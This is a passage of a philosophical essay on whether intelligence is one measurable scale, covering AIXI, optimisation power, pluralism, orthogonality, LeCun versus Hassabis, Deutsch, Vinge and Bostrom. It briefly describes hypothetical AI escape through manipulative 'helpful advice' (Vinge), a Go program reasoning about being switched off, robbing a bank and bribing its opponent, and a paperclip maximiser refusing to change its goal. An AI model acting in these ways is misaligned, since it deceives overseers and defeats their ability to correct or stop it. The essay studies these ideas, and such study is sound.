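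Another construction keeps the original test but builds AIXI on a machine that gives heavy weight to the hypothesis that any departure from some fixed policy leads to hell, meaning zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy unless it already expects very little reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that the hypothesis is false. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get about half. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI of this kind can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on the original test. They also prove that any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible score if the test is built on a suitable machine.

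They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", which seems slightly too strong. Once somebody has picked a machine, every agent's score is a definite number, even if nobody can calculate it. But we lack a reason to pick one machine over another.

### Replies

The standard practice of accepting only rankings that hold for every reference machine would leave no rankings at all. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in all computable environments and better in some. So if two agents ever perform differently, each beats the other in some environment, and a reference machine that gives enough weight to an environment where one agent wins will rank that agent higher.

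A more natural objection is that the machines in these proofs are contrived and that a sensible person would use a simple one, but it is hard to say what makes a machine simple without already having a machine to measure simplicity with. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do this by looking at how easily universal machines simulate one another, hoping that the process would settle on some machines over others, but it doesn't settle. Another idea is to allow only machines with short interpreters to and from some ordinary reference machine, but somebody has to choose the reference machine, and the rule might not exclude the contrived ones. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine that is dogmatic about a policy can run an ordinary machine's programs with about 10 extra bits. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends largely on the length of the policy's description, which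 is short for a policy such as "do nothing". *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers what it calls a partial answer, that if some class of machines is good for induction, its members can't be free to assign weights arbitrarily, but this doesn't identify the class.

Agreeing on one reference machine would make scores comparable, but the choice of machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two planks is longer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory to worlds with several agents, assumes a fixed machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point", an option that people converge on because it stands out. People could still write programs in their preferred languages by using an interpreter.

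The best reply may be to test it. Legg and Veness slightly adapted a minimal programming language with eight symbols, generated random programs in it, and used each program as an environment. They ran most of their agents on 10,000 samples. With long enough runs, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected, from random action through several standard learning algorithms to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs MC-AIXI ranked lower because it learns slowly. Legg and Veness then changed the number of symbols on the tape, the size of the observations, the order of observation and reward, and the time limit, and got much the same results each time. This is encouraging, and it was the first machine they tried. But all of the variations were small changes to one language, and Legg and Veness count the result as a single data point.

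Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, fixed a tiny machine with five instructions and ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. They used the results to calculate exactly what a predictor with that machine's version of simplicity would expect after seeing a few examples. The language models they tested answered up to 92 percent of the queries correctly. Yet in 45 of the 46 cases where the models' probabilities were available, those probabilities were further from the calculated ones than if the models had treated every next symbol as equally likely. Bigger models gave more correct answers, but their probabilities were no closer to the calculated ones. Ozelim and Zenil warn against calling this irrational, since nobody told the models about the machine. The result suggests that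 the sense of simplicity a model picks up from human writing differs from the one built into a small tape machine, so the choice of machine matters for real systems as well as contrived ones.

Legg and Veness also mention using a complex reference machine that resembles the real world, so that likely challenges get large weights. This would probably be the most useful choice, but the scale would no longer cover every possible mind, because it would rank minds by how well they would do in the real world.

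### Dividing by resources

A rival proposal also puts all minds on one scale but accounts for the resources they use. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky measures an agent's "optimisation power" by taking the fraction of possible outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got, and counting how many times the full range must be halved to reach that fraction. Each halving is one bit, so opening a lock with a million combinations, a one-in-a-million outcome, takes about 20 bits. Intelligence is then optimisation power divided by the resources used, a definition that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon took up in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). A burglar who tries combinations in turn needs about 500,000 attempts on average, while a locksmith who listens to the mechanism might need 50. Both achieve about 20 bits, but the locksmith achieves 10,000 times as many per attempt.

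This matches the ordinary idea that finding a clever way is more intelligent than trying every possibility. But it has a version of the reference machine problem, since somebody has to decide which outcomes to count and how. The ranking also depends on which resource one divides by, since a machine might do better than the locksmith per second but worse per unit of energy. A ratio also favours small systems, so one that achieves a single bit with one unit of resources beats one that achieves a thousand bits with two thousand units. Yudkowsky requires the optimisation to work across many domains, which excludes thermostats, but a modest generalist that uses very few resources could still outrank a system that cures cancer.

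Legg and Hutter reject this division. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would lead people to call it more efficient, but not more intelligent.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, includes limited resources in his definition of intelligence, which is the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system has finite capacity, has to respond in time, and may meet something it has never met before. Wang argues that such a system needs intelligence because it can't do everything. With unlimited time, a program can play perfect chess by following every line to the end, so it doesn't need to know which moves to ignore. That knowledge is most of what makes a human player good. On this view AIXI, which follows every line in every possible world, isn't the most intelligent agent, because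 an agent that can do that has no need of intelligence.

Legg and Hutter answer that if limits are unavoidable, there is no need to mention them, and that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. The second point is good, but the first is weaker because leaving out the limits affects what ranks highest on the scale. It also allows giant look-up tables to count as intelligent. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can score well by memorising what AIXI would do up to some fixed step, and a large enough table can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Legg and Hutter don't mind, since they care only about what the agent can do. Anyone who thinks a table isn't intelligent, however well it performs, should prefer Wang's definition, although it provides no formula.

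### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

If AIXI has the highest possible score, intelligence has an upper limit, so at face value it can't explode. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses games to examine this limit. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, nobody could behave more intelligently than a player who never loses, and faster computers would only produce the same moves sooner. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but following every line to the end takes so much computation that players can only get closer to it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

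The real world is far richer than chess, and he leaves open whether its limit matters. Among agents that are all close to AIXI, a tiny lead in score might decide who survives, as a split second decides a race. (He also notes that one can rescale the numbers so that the limit disappears.)

If people are far below AIXI, machines could surpass them by an enormous distance before reaching that limit. If people are already close to it, even machines with huge computing power would be more intelligent but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter doubts that people are that close, though he takes the possibility seriously because behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to make sense given the right goal. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, not just faster, and he sees no good argument that the series should stop with us.

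Events since then support him, at least in some fields. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has proved a result about the equations of fluid flow, and that it rewrote a 500,000-line program in another language in under two weeks. The rewrite could mostly reflect speed, but the proof suggests that human mathematicians were not near the limit of mathematics.

None of this gives people a score. Legg and Hutter suggested in 2007 that their score might not be especially high compared with those of some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Legg and Veness report a related test, with small artificial environments, in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. They suspect this was because the environments followed random patterns of a kind that suits algorithms. In Legg and Veness's own sample, programs of 10 symbols or fewer made up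 almost 40 percent of the environments, and people and machines may both do nearly as well as possible in environments that small. The gap between a person and AIXI could therefore be modest on the scale even if it included every unsolved problem that people care about.

### A continuum, but not literally

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues treat the universal intelligence score as a continuum. Human-level AI lies somewhere along it, superintelligence (which they define by comparison with large groups of human experts) lies well above that, and AIXI is the end point. They argue that because the scale is continuous, people can discuss how machines might get from one region to the next without first setting exact thresholds.

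But they add that their use of the score "is not literal". Nobody can calculate it, and they concede that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. They also accept that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. As one remedy, they consider narrowing the tasks to those of current and future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would void many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also suggest just making those tasks less likely. Both versions would make the definition depend on human interests, which it was meant to avoid.

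AIXI is a method of learning, so the fair comparison is with the design and training procedure of today's models. A fair comparison with a finished model requires giving AIXI the same training data first. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only once the set is broad enough.

Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell engineers how to build a modern engine. The comparison is a little generous to the theory, because thermodynamics did give engineers a temperature scale that can rank any two bodies. The universal score would rise smoothly as ideal algorithms were given more computation, but Genewein and colleagues expect that real systems may have jagged capability profiles, strong in some abilities and weak in others. Agents A and B both have jagged profiles, and nobody can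 order them on the continuum without first choosing the weights.

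## The view that there are many abilities and no single scale

Legg and Hutter's scale depends on weights, and nobody has found a reason to prefer one set of weights to another. Some people think there is no right set. They think that minds have many separate abilities, that "intelligence" is a loose name for the collection, and that there is often no answer to whether a machine is smarter than a person.

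### Kelly's missing ladder

The best-known popular version of this view comes from Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) objects to picturing intelligence as a single scale like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses higher up, and machines rising past every human. He says intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

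He compares this picture to the old ladder of evolution, on which fish became reptiles and reptiles climbed towards us. A better drawing of the tree of life is a disk, with the earliest organisms at the centre and every living species on the rim. Humans share the rim with cockroaches and clams, because all of them come from equally long lines of successful reproduction. This doesn't prove much about intelligence, though, because equally evolved species can still rank differently on a single scale, as blue whales and squirrels do on weight.

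Kelly's other, better example is that nobody has a measurement that would rank a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel by intelligence. A squirrel, he says, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, but it is dim in most other ways. Calculators and search engines are just as uneven in their abilities. He expects engineers to keep inventing kinds of thinking that don't exist in nature, much as they built aeroplanes with propellers and fixed wings although birds flap. He would call the results different from us rather than smarter. He thinks an intelligence explosion would look more like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, than like a bomb.

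Kelly also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", because engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss Army knife, for example, does many jobs but none of them very well. After 200 years of industry, machines collectively can outrun and outlift anybody, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

This prediction is a separate claim, and it seems weaker. Trade-offs limit a tool of fixed size, but a machine can contain many tools. A program that passes chess positions to a chess engine and sums to a calculator has the strengths of both, though it needs some extra hardware and a way to decide which tool to use.

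### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more carefully against the "linear model", on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they draw the opposite conclusion because, they argue, there are enormously many goals and environments, and no natural way to sort them into types or to say how much each type should count.

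Anyone who wanted to measure intelligence on a single scale would have to divide thinking into types of task, weight the types, test a system on each, and combine the results, perhaps with a rule that gross incompetence at something important lowers the total. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if one model built this way gave the system a score of 3.56, there would always be another, about equally plausible, that gave a very different score. They use vision as an example. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and leaving it out would omit a large part of human thinking, but it isn't clear why it belongs in the same total as word puzzles.

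An IQ test doesn't solve this problem. A high score may go along with broader abilities in people, but in a language model it shows that the model is good at that kind of test.

They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning only that AI's pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes chatbots as "savant systems", far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Schneider warns that anyone who expects AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard.

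Researchers can make an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that no person sees a difference. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers making such errors were responding consistently to real patterns in the images, ones that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a program that takes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot. The error alone doesn't show that the program lacks outstanding general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. Critics took such failures as proof that the programs had understood nothing. That inference would make sense if intelligence were a single quantity, since a system that fails at something very easy would then presumably be far down the scale.

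Chilson and Schwitzgebel think of general intelligence as breadth, so failures across many kinds of task would still count against a system on their account. A single blind spot can also matter a great deal in practice. A driverless car that can't detect one type of lorry is dangerous however well it does at everything else.

### Ranking without weights

The argument about weights has an exception. Suppose three minds get these marks out of 100:

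| | Recall | Planning | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| Q | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| R | 95 | 70 | 65 |

As with agents A and B earlier, the order of P and Q depends on the weights. P leads Q by 40 marks on recall and trails by 30 on planning. If recall gets a share *w* of their combined weight and planning gets the rest, P ranks higher when 40*w* is greater than 30(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 3/7 (about 43 percent).

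R is at least as good as P and Q at everything and better at something. R therefore gets the highest total whatever positive weights one picks. Economists and decision theorists call this dominance.

Judging dominance also requires only the order of scores on each test. Adding up marks requires knowing how many marks on recall ten marks on planning are worth, so each test needs at least an interval scale. If the examiners stretched the planning scale so that 70 became 100 while 40 stayed the same, P's stronger test would need 60 percent of the weight, instead of 43, for P to beat Q, but R would still rank first.

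"Smarter than humans" has a clear meaning when a machine is at least as good as people at everything and better at something. The ultraintelligent machine Good described in 1965 fits that description. Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to granting that some rankings stay the same when abilities are weighted differently when they say that chess programs and driverless cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

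Most definitions of superintelligence require a machine to be better than people at "nearly all" tasks, or something similar, rather than at every task. Suppose a machine beats people at 98 abilities out of 100 and loses at two, always by the same margin. People then score higher overall only if those two abilities get more than half of the total weight. Someone could defend that weighting, but it would need a justification. The ranking therefore depends on the weights only slightly.

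A bigger difficulty is who draws up the list of abilities, because a longer list makes dominance harder. If two minds are evenly matched and their abilities vary independently, the chance that a given one of them wins at all ten abilities is 1 in 1,024, and at all twenty it is about 1 in a million. Even a mind with a 99 percent chance of winning each contest would win all of a hundred independent contests only about 37 percent of the time. These odds improve greatly if abilities rise together, as they tend to in people. But a long enough list will include abilities as narrow as remembering where a particular squirrel left its acorns, and on an unlimited list no mind dominates any other, as Leike and Hutter proved for the set of all computable environments.

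"Smarter than humans" therefore has a definite meaning relative to a list of abilities. The obvious list is everything people can do. This is a sensible choice for people, but it makes the definition depend on humans again.

### Two readings of the same results

Why do researchers who look at the same models disagree so much about them? Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace much of the disagreement to unstated beliefs about what intelligence is. Realists think it is a single capacity that every intelligent system has to some degree. Pluralists think it is many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent in a particular setting. Many researchers are somewhere in between, for instance believing in a single capacity but testing abilities one at a time because nobody can measure it yet. The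 two camps read the evidence roughly like this:

| Observation | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger models do steadily better on many tests | They are converging on a universal form of intelligence | Developers have optimised for those tests |
| An ability appears suddenly at a certain size | More computation has produced a new kind of reasoning | A pass mark has made smooth progress look sudden |
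| A model fails at planning or physical common sense | Engineers can supply what is missing | The model works in a fundamentally different way from people |
| AI could do harm | The main danger is a superintelligence pursuing its own goals | There are many separate dangers, each in its own setting |

To illustrate the pluralist point about pass marks, suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 90 to 99 percent as it grows. Its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1 to 35 to 90 percent. A test that gives credit only for fully correct answers will show an ability that appears suddenly from almost nothing.

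Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate opposite readings mainly by contrasting a 2023 paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in the language model GPT-4 with Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The pairing is odd because Mitchell wrote in 2021, two years before GPT-4 came out. She was warning more generally that success at a narrow task may not be a step towards anything broader.

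Their more useful example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. This method suits empty ground but would do badly in a forest. A realist says that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a path, in different ways. A pluralist answers that ants and people are doing two quite different things, which humans describe as "finding a path". It is hard to imagine an observation that would decide between the two views.

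Evidence seems more likely to settle disagreements about failures. In 2023 realists called GPT-4's weakness at long-term planning a missing component. Models have since begun to finish whole freelance projects, so the realists' forecast was better on that weakness. But a pluralist can accept this and say that engineers have added one more ability to the collection.

Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism has a drawback. If every way of thinking that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving animal is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists should ask about other properties, such as how dangerous one agent is to another. Someone worried about a powerful machine might be content to ask about danger instead of intelligence.

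### Whether the word shifts in mid-argument

If "intelligence" has several meanings, an argument can go wrong by switching meanings between steps. Critics say the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this mistake in *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known case that machines with superhuman intelligence could be dangerous. Bostrom uses the word in at least three senses: the ability to do the cognitive tasks that people can do, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at prediction and planning.

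His version of Good's argument starts from the first sense, since designing AI is one of the tasks people can do. It then relies on the second, because only a quantity can grow faster and faster. When he argues that a superintelligence could have any goal, he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at planning. The critics say that no single sense makes all of these steps plausible.

Part of the argument survives if superhuman intelligence means dominance, or beating people at every task. A dominant machine would beat people at designing AI and at planning, without any change in what "intelligence" means. However, this doesn't establish how fast its abilities would grow. A defender can say that the machine might improve many abilities at once, but then has to explain how each improvement speeds up the next. Chalmers tried to explain this without a general measure of intelligence.

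Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, concentrate on goals. They reduce the standard argument to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)

These premises are supposed to imply that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but think they use "intelligence" in different senses. On their reading, the first is about general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If so, the argument is invalid. They compare instrumental intelligence to that of a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to that of a general,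 who has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon's main illustration is an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not to conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. This limit seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon, who ask why a program that could think of robbing a bank to win at Go wouldn't also ask whether winning is worth it.

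The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the program wouldn't have to stop. It could consider all of those thoughts and reject some of them. For example, greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that belief is false. For a program whose only goal is to win at Go, "better" means more wins, and by that standard keeping a promise is no better in itself than breaking it. If "better" means "better according to the Ten Commandments", the program can recognize that murder is worse and give that no weight.

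Reflection would probably not change its goal either. A machine considering whether to swap its goal has to judge the swap by the goal it has now. If that goal is to make paperclips, it will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be keeping the goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a stronger machine offering it a huge number of paperclips in return for changing its goal. He concludes that both premises can use instrumental intelligence, so the argument is valid after all.

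He admits one possible exception, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. He doubts this but doesn't rule it out. He also concedes that his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a more recent objection, from biology. It rejects the separation of intelligence from values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This is plausible for animals, but it shows that evolved minds have some values or other, which is consistent with a machine having very strange ones.

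Häggström seems to have the better of this exchange, and pluralism about abilities helps to show why. Reasoning well about ethics is an ability, and a machine that dominates people would have more of it. Acting on the conclusions is a matter of what one wants. A good con man understands honesty very well. (Häggström himself agrees that intelligence has many dimensions. He counts an agent as more intelligent when it gains on at least one of them and loses on none, which is the dominance rule.)

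### Levels without a number

People who worry about superintelligence often grant that intelligence isn't one quantity but say that this makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do so in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer no, but say that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and there is still an obvious gap between people, who have been to the moon, and chimpanzees. They argue that a similar gap could open between machines and people.

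In *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, the blogger Daniel Reeves borrows a comparison between intelligence and size from a spoof paper. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human. According to the spoof, "larger" might mean taller, heavier or greater in volume, and people vary on all of these, so any future machine will surely be larger in some ways and smaller in others. The argument must be wrong, since a cargo ship exceeds any human on all three measures.

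The joke is an effective reply to Kelly's claim that the comparison is meaningless. But a cargo ship is an easy case because it is taller, heavier and more voluminous than any person. It is harder to say whether a flagpole is larger than a hippopotamus, since the flagpole is taller but the hippopotamus is heavier. Measures of size also go together for a physical reason, since doubling an object in every direction gives it eight times the volume, whereas no similar law is known for mental abilities.

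Chimpanzees are a harder case for Yudkowsky and Soares because, as Reeves concludes, an adult human isn't smarter than a chimp in literally every way. He says this doesn't matter, because people can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimps survive because people let them. That is true, and may be enough for an argument about danger. But Reeves is ranking the two species by their power over the world, which amounts to weighting each ability by how much it contributes to that power. He is also crediting each person with what billions of people have built up over thousands of years. One person alone in a forest, without tools or teachers, would look much less impressive next to a chimpanzee.

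So levels can exist without a single scale, but one has to say what they are levels of. Reeves does this fairly clearly for AGI, which he defines as the point where nobody can identify any way in which AI is less capable than people. That is close to dominance over a list of human abilities. One reader replied that this point may never come, because AI will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb however skilled it gets. The reader added that this would make a catastrophe weirder but would not rule it out.

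### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent people in AI argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing. He said people are highly specialised but think of themselves as general. His example was chess, at which "we suck", because a brain can't hold enough possible lines of play in memory. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence" because human intelligence is specialised.

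Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but wrote that a brain is general because its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

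Two months later, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, set out his side of the argument at length. It answers that people with finite time and memory can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The arithmetic supports this. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ different rules for turning the answers to ten yes-or-no questions into a single yes-or-no answer, a number with 309 digits, and nobody could learn more than a minute fraction of them. But almost all of those rules are patternless tables that nobody would want to learn, so being unable to learn them hardly seems a blind spot.

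Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and learn useful tasks people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They rightly complain that people use "AGI" to mean very different things. Some people think AGI is already here, including four researchers at the University of California San Diego whose case Erika Johnson reported for the university.

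But their own proposal also has the problem of weights. If one system learns languages in an hour and surgery in a year, and another does the reverse, somebody has to decide which learns faster. The proposal also depends on which extra tasks are useful, and they don't define "utility".

The goal is again dominance, except that the system must be able to overtake people at each task but needn't be ahead at all of them at once. In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter noticed that LeCun denies that AGI exists, yet expects machines to surpass people "in all domains where humans are intelligent". Most people would call that AGI. On this point, LeCun and Hassabis disagree mainly about the word "general".

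They do differ about what makes a mind general. Hassabis's standard is very easy to meet in one respect, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also run any learning program, given enough time. By this standard, the laptop, the brain and the best language model are equally general, and differ only in what they have already learned and in how much time and memory they need to learn the rest.

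## The view that superhuman minds would differ only in speed and memory

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that a superhuman mind could think faster than people and remember more, but couldn't understand anything that people are incapable of understanding. One argument for a view like this is that a laptop, a brain and a language model could all learn the same things given enough time and memory. If so, perhaps no mind can be superior to another in kind.

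### Deutsch's argument from universality

The argument borrows an idea from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which could carry out any calculation that any other computing machine could, given the right program and enough time and memory. For example, an old phone with enough added storage could run any program that a supercomputer runs, though more slowly.

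The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, asked him why machines would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Together with his writings, his answer comes to five premises:

1. The brain is a universal computer, so its hardware limits which programs it can run only through speed and memory.
2. People can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
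3. Any special part that a mind might need, such as a piece of brain for love or for mathematical insight, just does more computing. An artificial device that sent the same signals could replace it.
4. All thinking beings create explanations in fundamentally the same way.
5. The world is explicable, and nothing in it is explicable only to superior beings.

The theory of computation supports the first three premises, though it doesn't show how easily anyone could extend a brain. The other two are philosophical. Deutsch (2019) bases the fourth on the work of Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, and concludes that any machine able to create explanations would be a person, to whom ideas like culture, disobedience and morality apply.

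The fifth premise comes close to assuming the conclusion. Deutsch defends it in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that the forum thread *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, much as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that our brains lack something else, Deutsch thinks he is appealing to the supernatural. This seems unfair to Rees, since quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees without being supernatural.

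Several people in the thread object that computing something isn't the same as understanding it. A person with enough paper and time could work through a superintelligence's program by hand and have no idea what any of it meant. Deutsch doesn't claim otherwise. In the book he treats the ability to explain anything as a further kind of universality, which he thinks people reached in a single jump, though he says he assumes this only tentatively. Turing's result shows that people could run the program, but the claim that they could understand it depends on Deutsch's conjecture.

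Deutsch also accepts that some calculations take too long. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Thirty cities allow about 4.4 × 10³⁰ trips, and a computer checking a billion every second would take ten thousand times the age of the universe to check them all. Deutsch counts this as a limit of speed. But a method published in 1962, which builds the answer up from shorter trips, needs only about 10¹² steps, or roughly a quarter of an hour at a billion steps a second. Knowing the method helps more here than a faster computer would, so minds would differ in what they know as well as in speed and memory. Deutsch can allow this, since people can learn methods.

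More than a fifth of Americans in a national literacy survey couldn't manage tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip, and Patel asked Deutsch whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, if they wanted to and took in the culture that physics belongs to. Brain damage aside, he thinks such differences lie in people's software. Patel pointed out that the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that some unnoticed trait might lead different parents to treat the twins alike. That is possible, but he had no evidence for it, and a theory is hard to test if any result against it can be put down to an unnoticed trait.

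Deutsch even guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind, if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. In that case the gulf between apes and people is mostly one of software. A change of software has then produced a difference in kind at least once, and he needs a reason why it couldn't happen again. His reason is that universality has no next level. A typewriter with missing keys can't write every book, and one with a full set of letters can. Adding more keys after that doesn't extend the range of books it can write. (A full keyboard doesn't make anyone a novelist, of course.)

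Deutsch told The Spectator Australia that general intelligence is nowhere near and that large language models are not the way to it. But according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he agreed with OpenAI's Sam Altman that a future model would change his mind if it solved quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it had picked that problem.

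### A dog's mind run very fast

The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge thought that speed was the less interesting way to be superhuman. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses "weak superhumanity" to mean a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster. Such a mind could still be formidable. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner has more than eleven days to think for each second that passes for the masters, and Vinge has little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would give them "helpful advice" that led to an escape.

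Vinge argues that "strong superhumanity" would be more than a faster mind. He admits that he can't say precisely what it would be like, but he asks whether a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He clearly expects the answer to be no.

Deutsch would presumably agree with Vinge that speeding up a dog's mind wouldn't give it human insight. He told Patel that a dog stuck in a bush only shakes itself until it gets free, because it has no notion of making things temporarily worse in order to get out. If it ran a million times faster, it would just shake itself that much faster. Deutsch and Vinge disagree about whether any possible mind could surpass people in the way people surpass dogs. Vinge's comparison makes such a mind easy to imagine, but it can't show that one is possible. Deutsch thinks people have crossed a threshold that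 dogs have not, and that there are no further thresholds to cross.

Vinge's own essay also makes the contrast between speed and kind less sharp, because it presents a new kind of ability as a gain in speed. He says that animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, which tries things out in the real world, whereas people try them out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster.

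If superhuman minds are only weakly superhuman, people can keep using the word "intelligence" as they do now. Strong superhumanity might need another word, or a much broader sense of "intelligence". A dog has no concept of proving a theorem, and people might have no concept of what a strongly superhuman mind does. Vinge says that we would have to discard our existing models, an idea similar to Kurzweil's event horizon.

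### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom separates three ways in which a system could be far more intelligent than people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises them:

| Form | What it could do | What it would mean for the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Whatever a human mind can do, but much faster | More of the same |
| Collective | Outperform individuals by combining many smaller intellects | The same abilities, credited to a group |
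| Quality | Intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice | Possibly new abilities that the word doesn't yet cover |

According to Leo and Pablo in *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom counts a collective system as superintelligent only if the whole vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains, so no existing company or university qualifies.

The forms suit different tasks. A person who works ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one would. Ten people can work through ten separate archives about as quickly as one very fast person, though they then have to tell each other what they found. According to the guide, "ten times as fast" and "ten times as many" have clear meanings, but it is unclear how to multiply quality by ten.

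Bostrom explains quality of intelligence by analogy with the difference between people and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental ability. Someone who can't recognise faces would not gain the ability by staring at them for longer. Deutsch's third premise applies here, since a device that did the missing computing could supply the ability. But the device would supply a particular program, which somebody would have to know how to write, rather than speed or memory in general.

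Bostrom also distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by building something else. He thinks all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. This claim resembles Deutsch's universality but is weaker. It allows that a fast human-like mind might design a machine with higher-quality intelligence and not understand its thinking, whereas Deutsch says the designer could come to understand it.

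### Who would notice an explosion?

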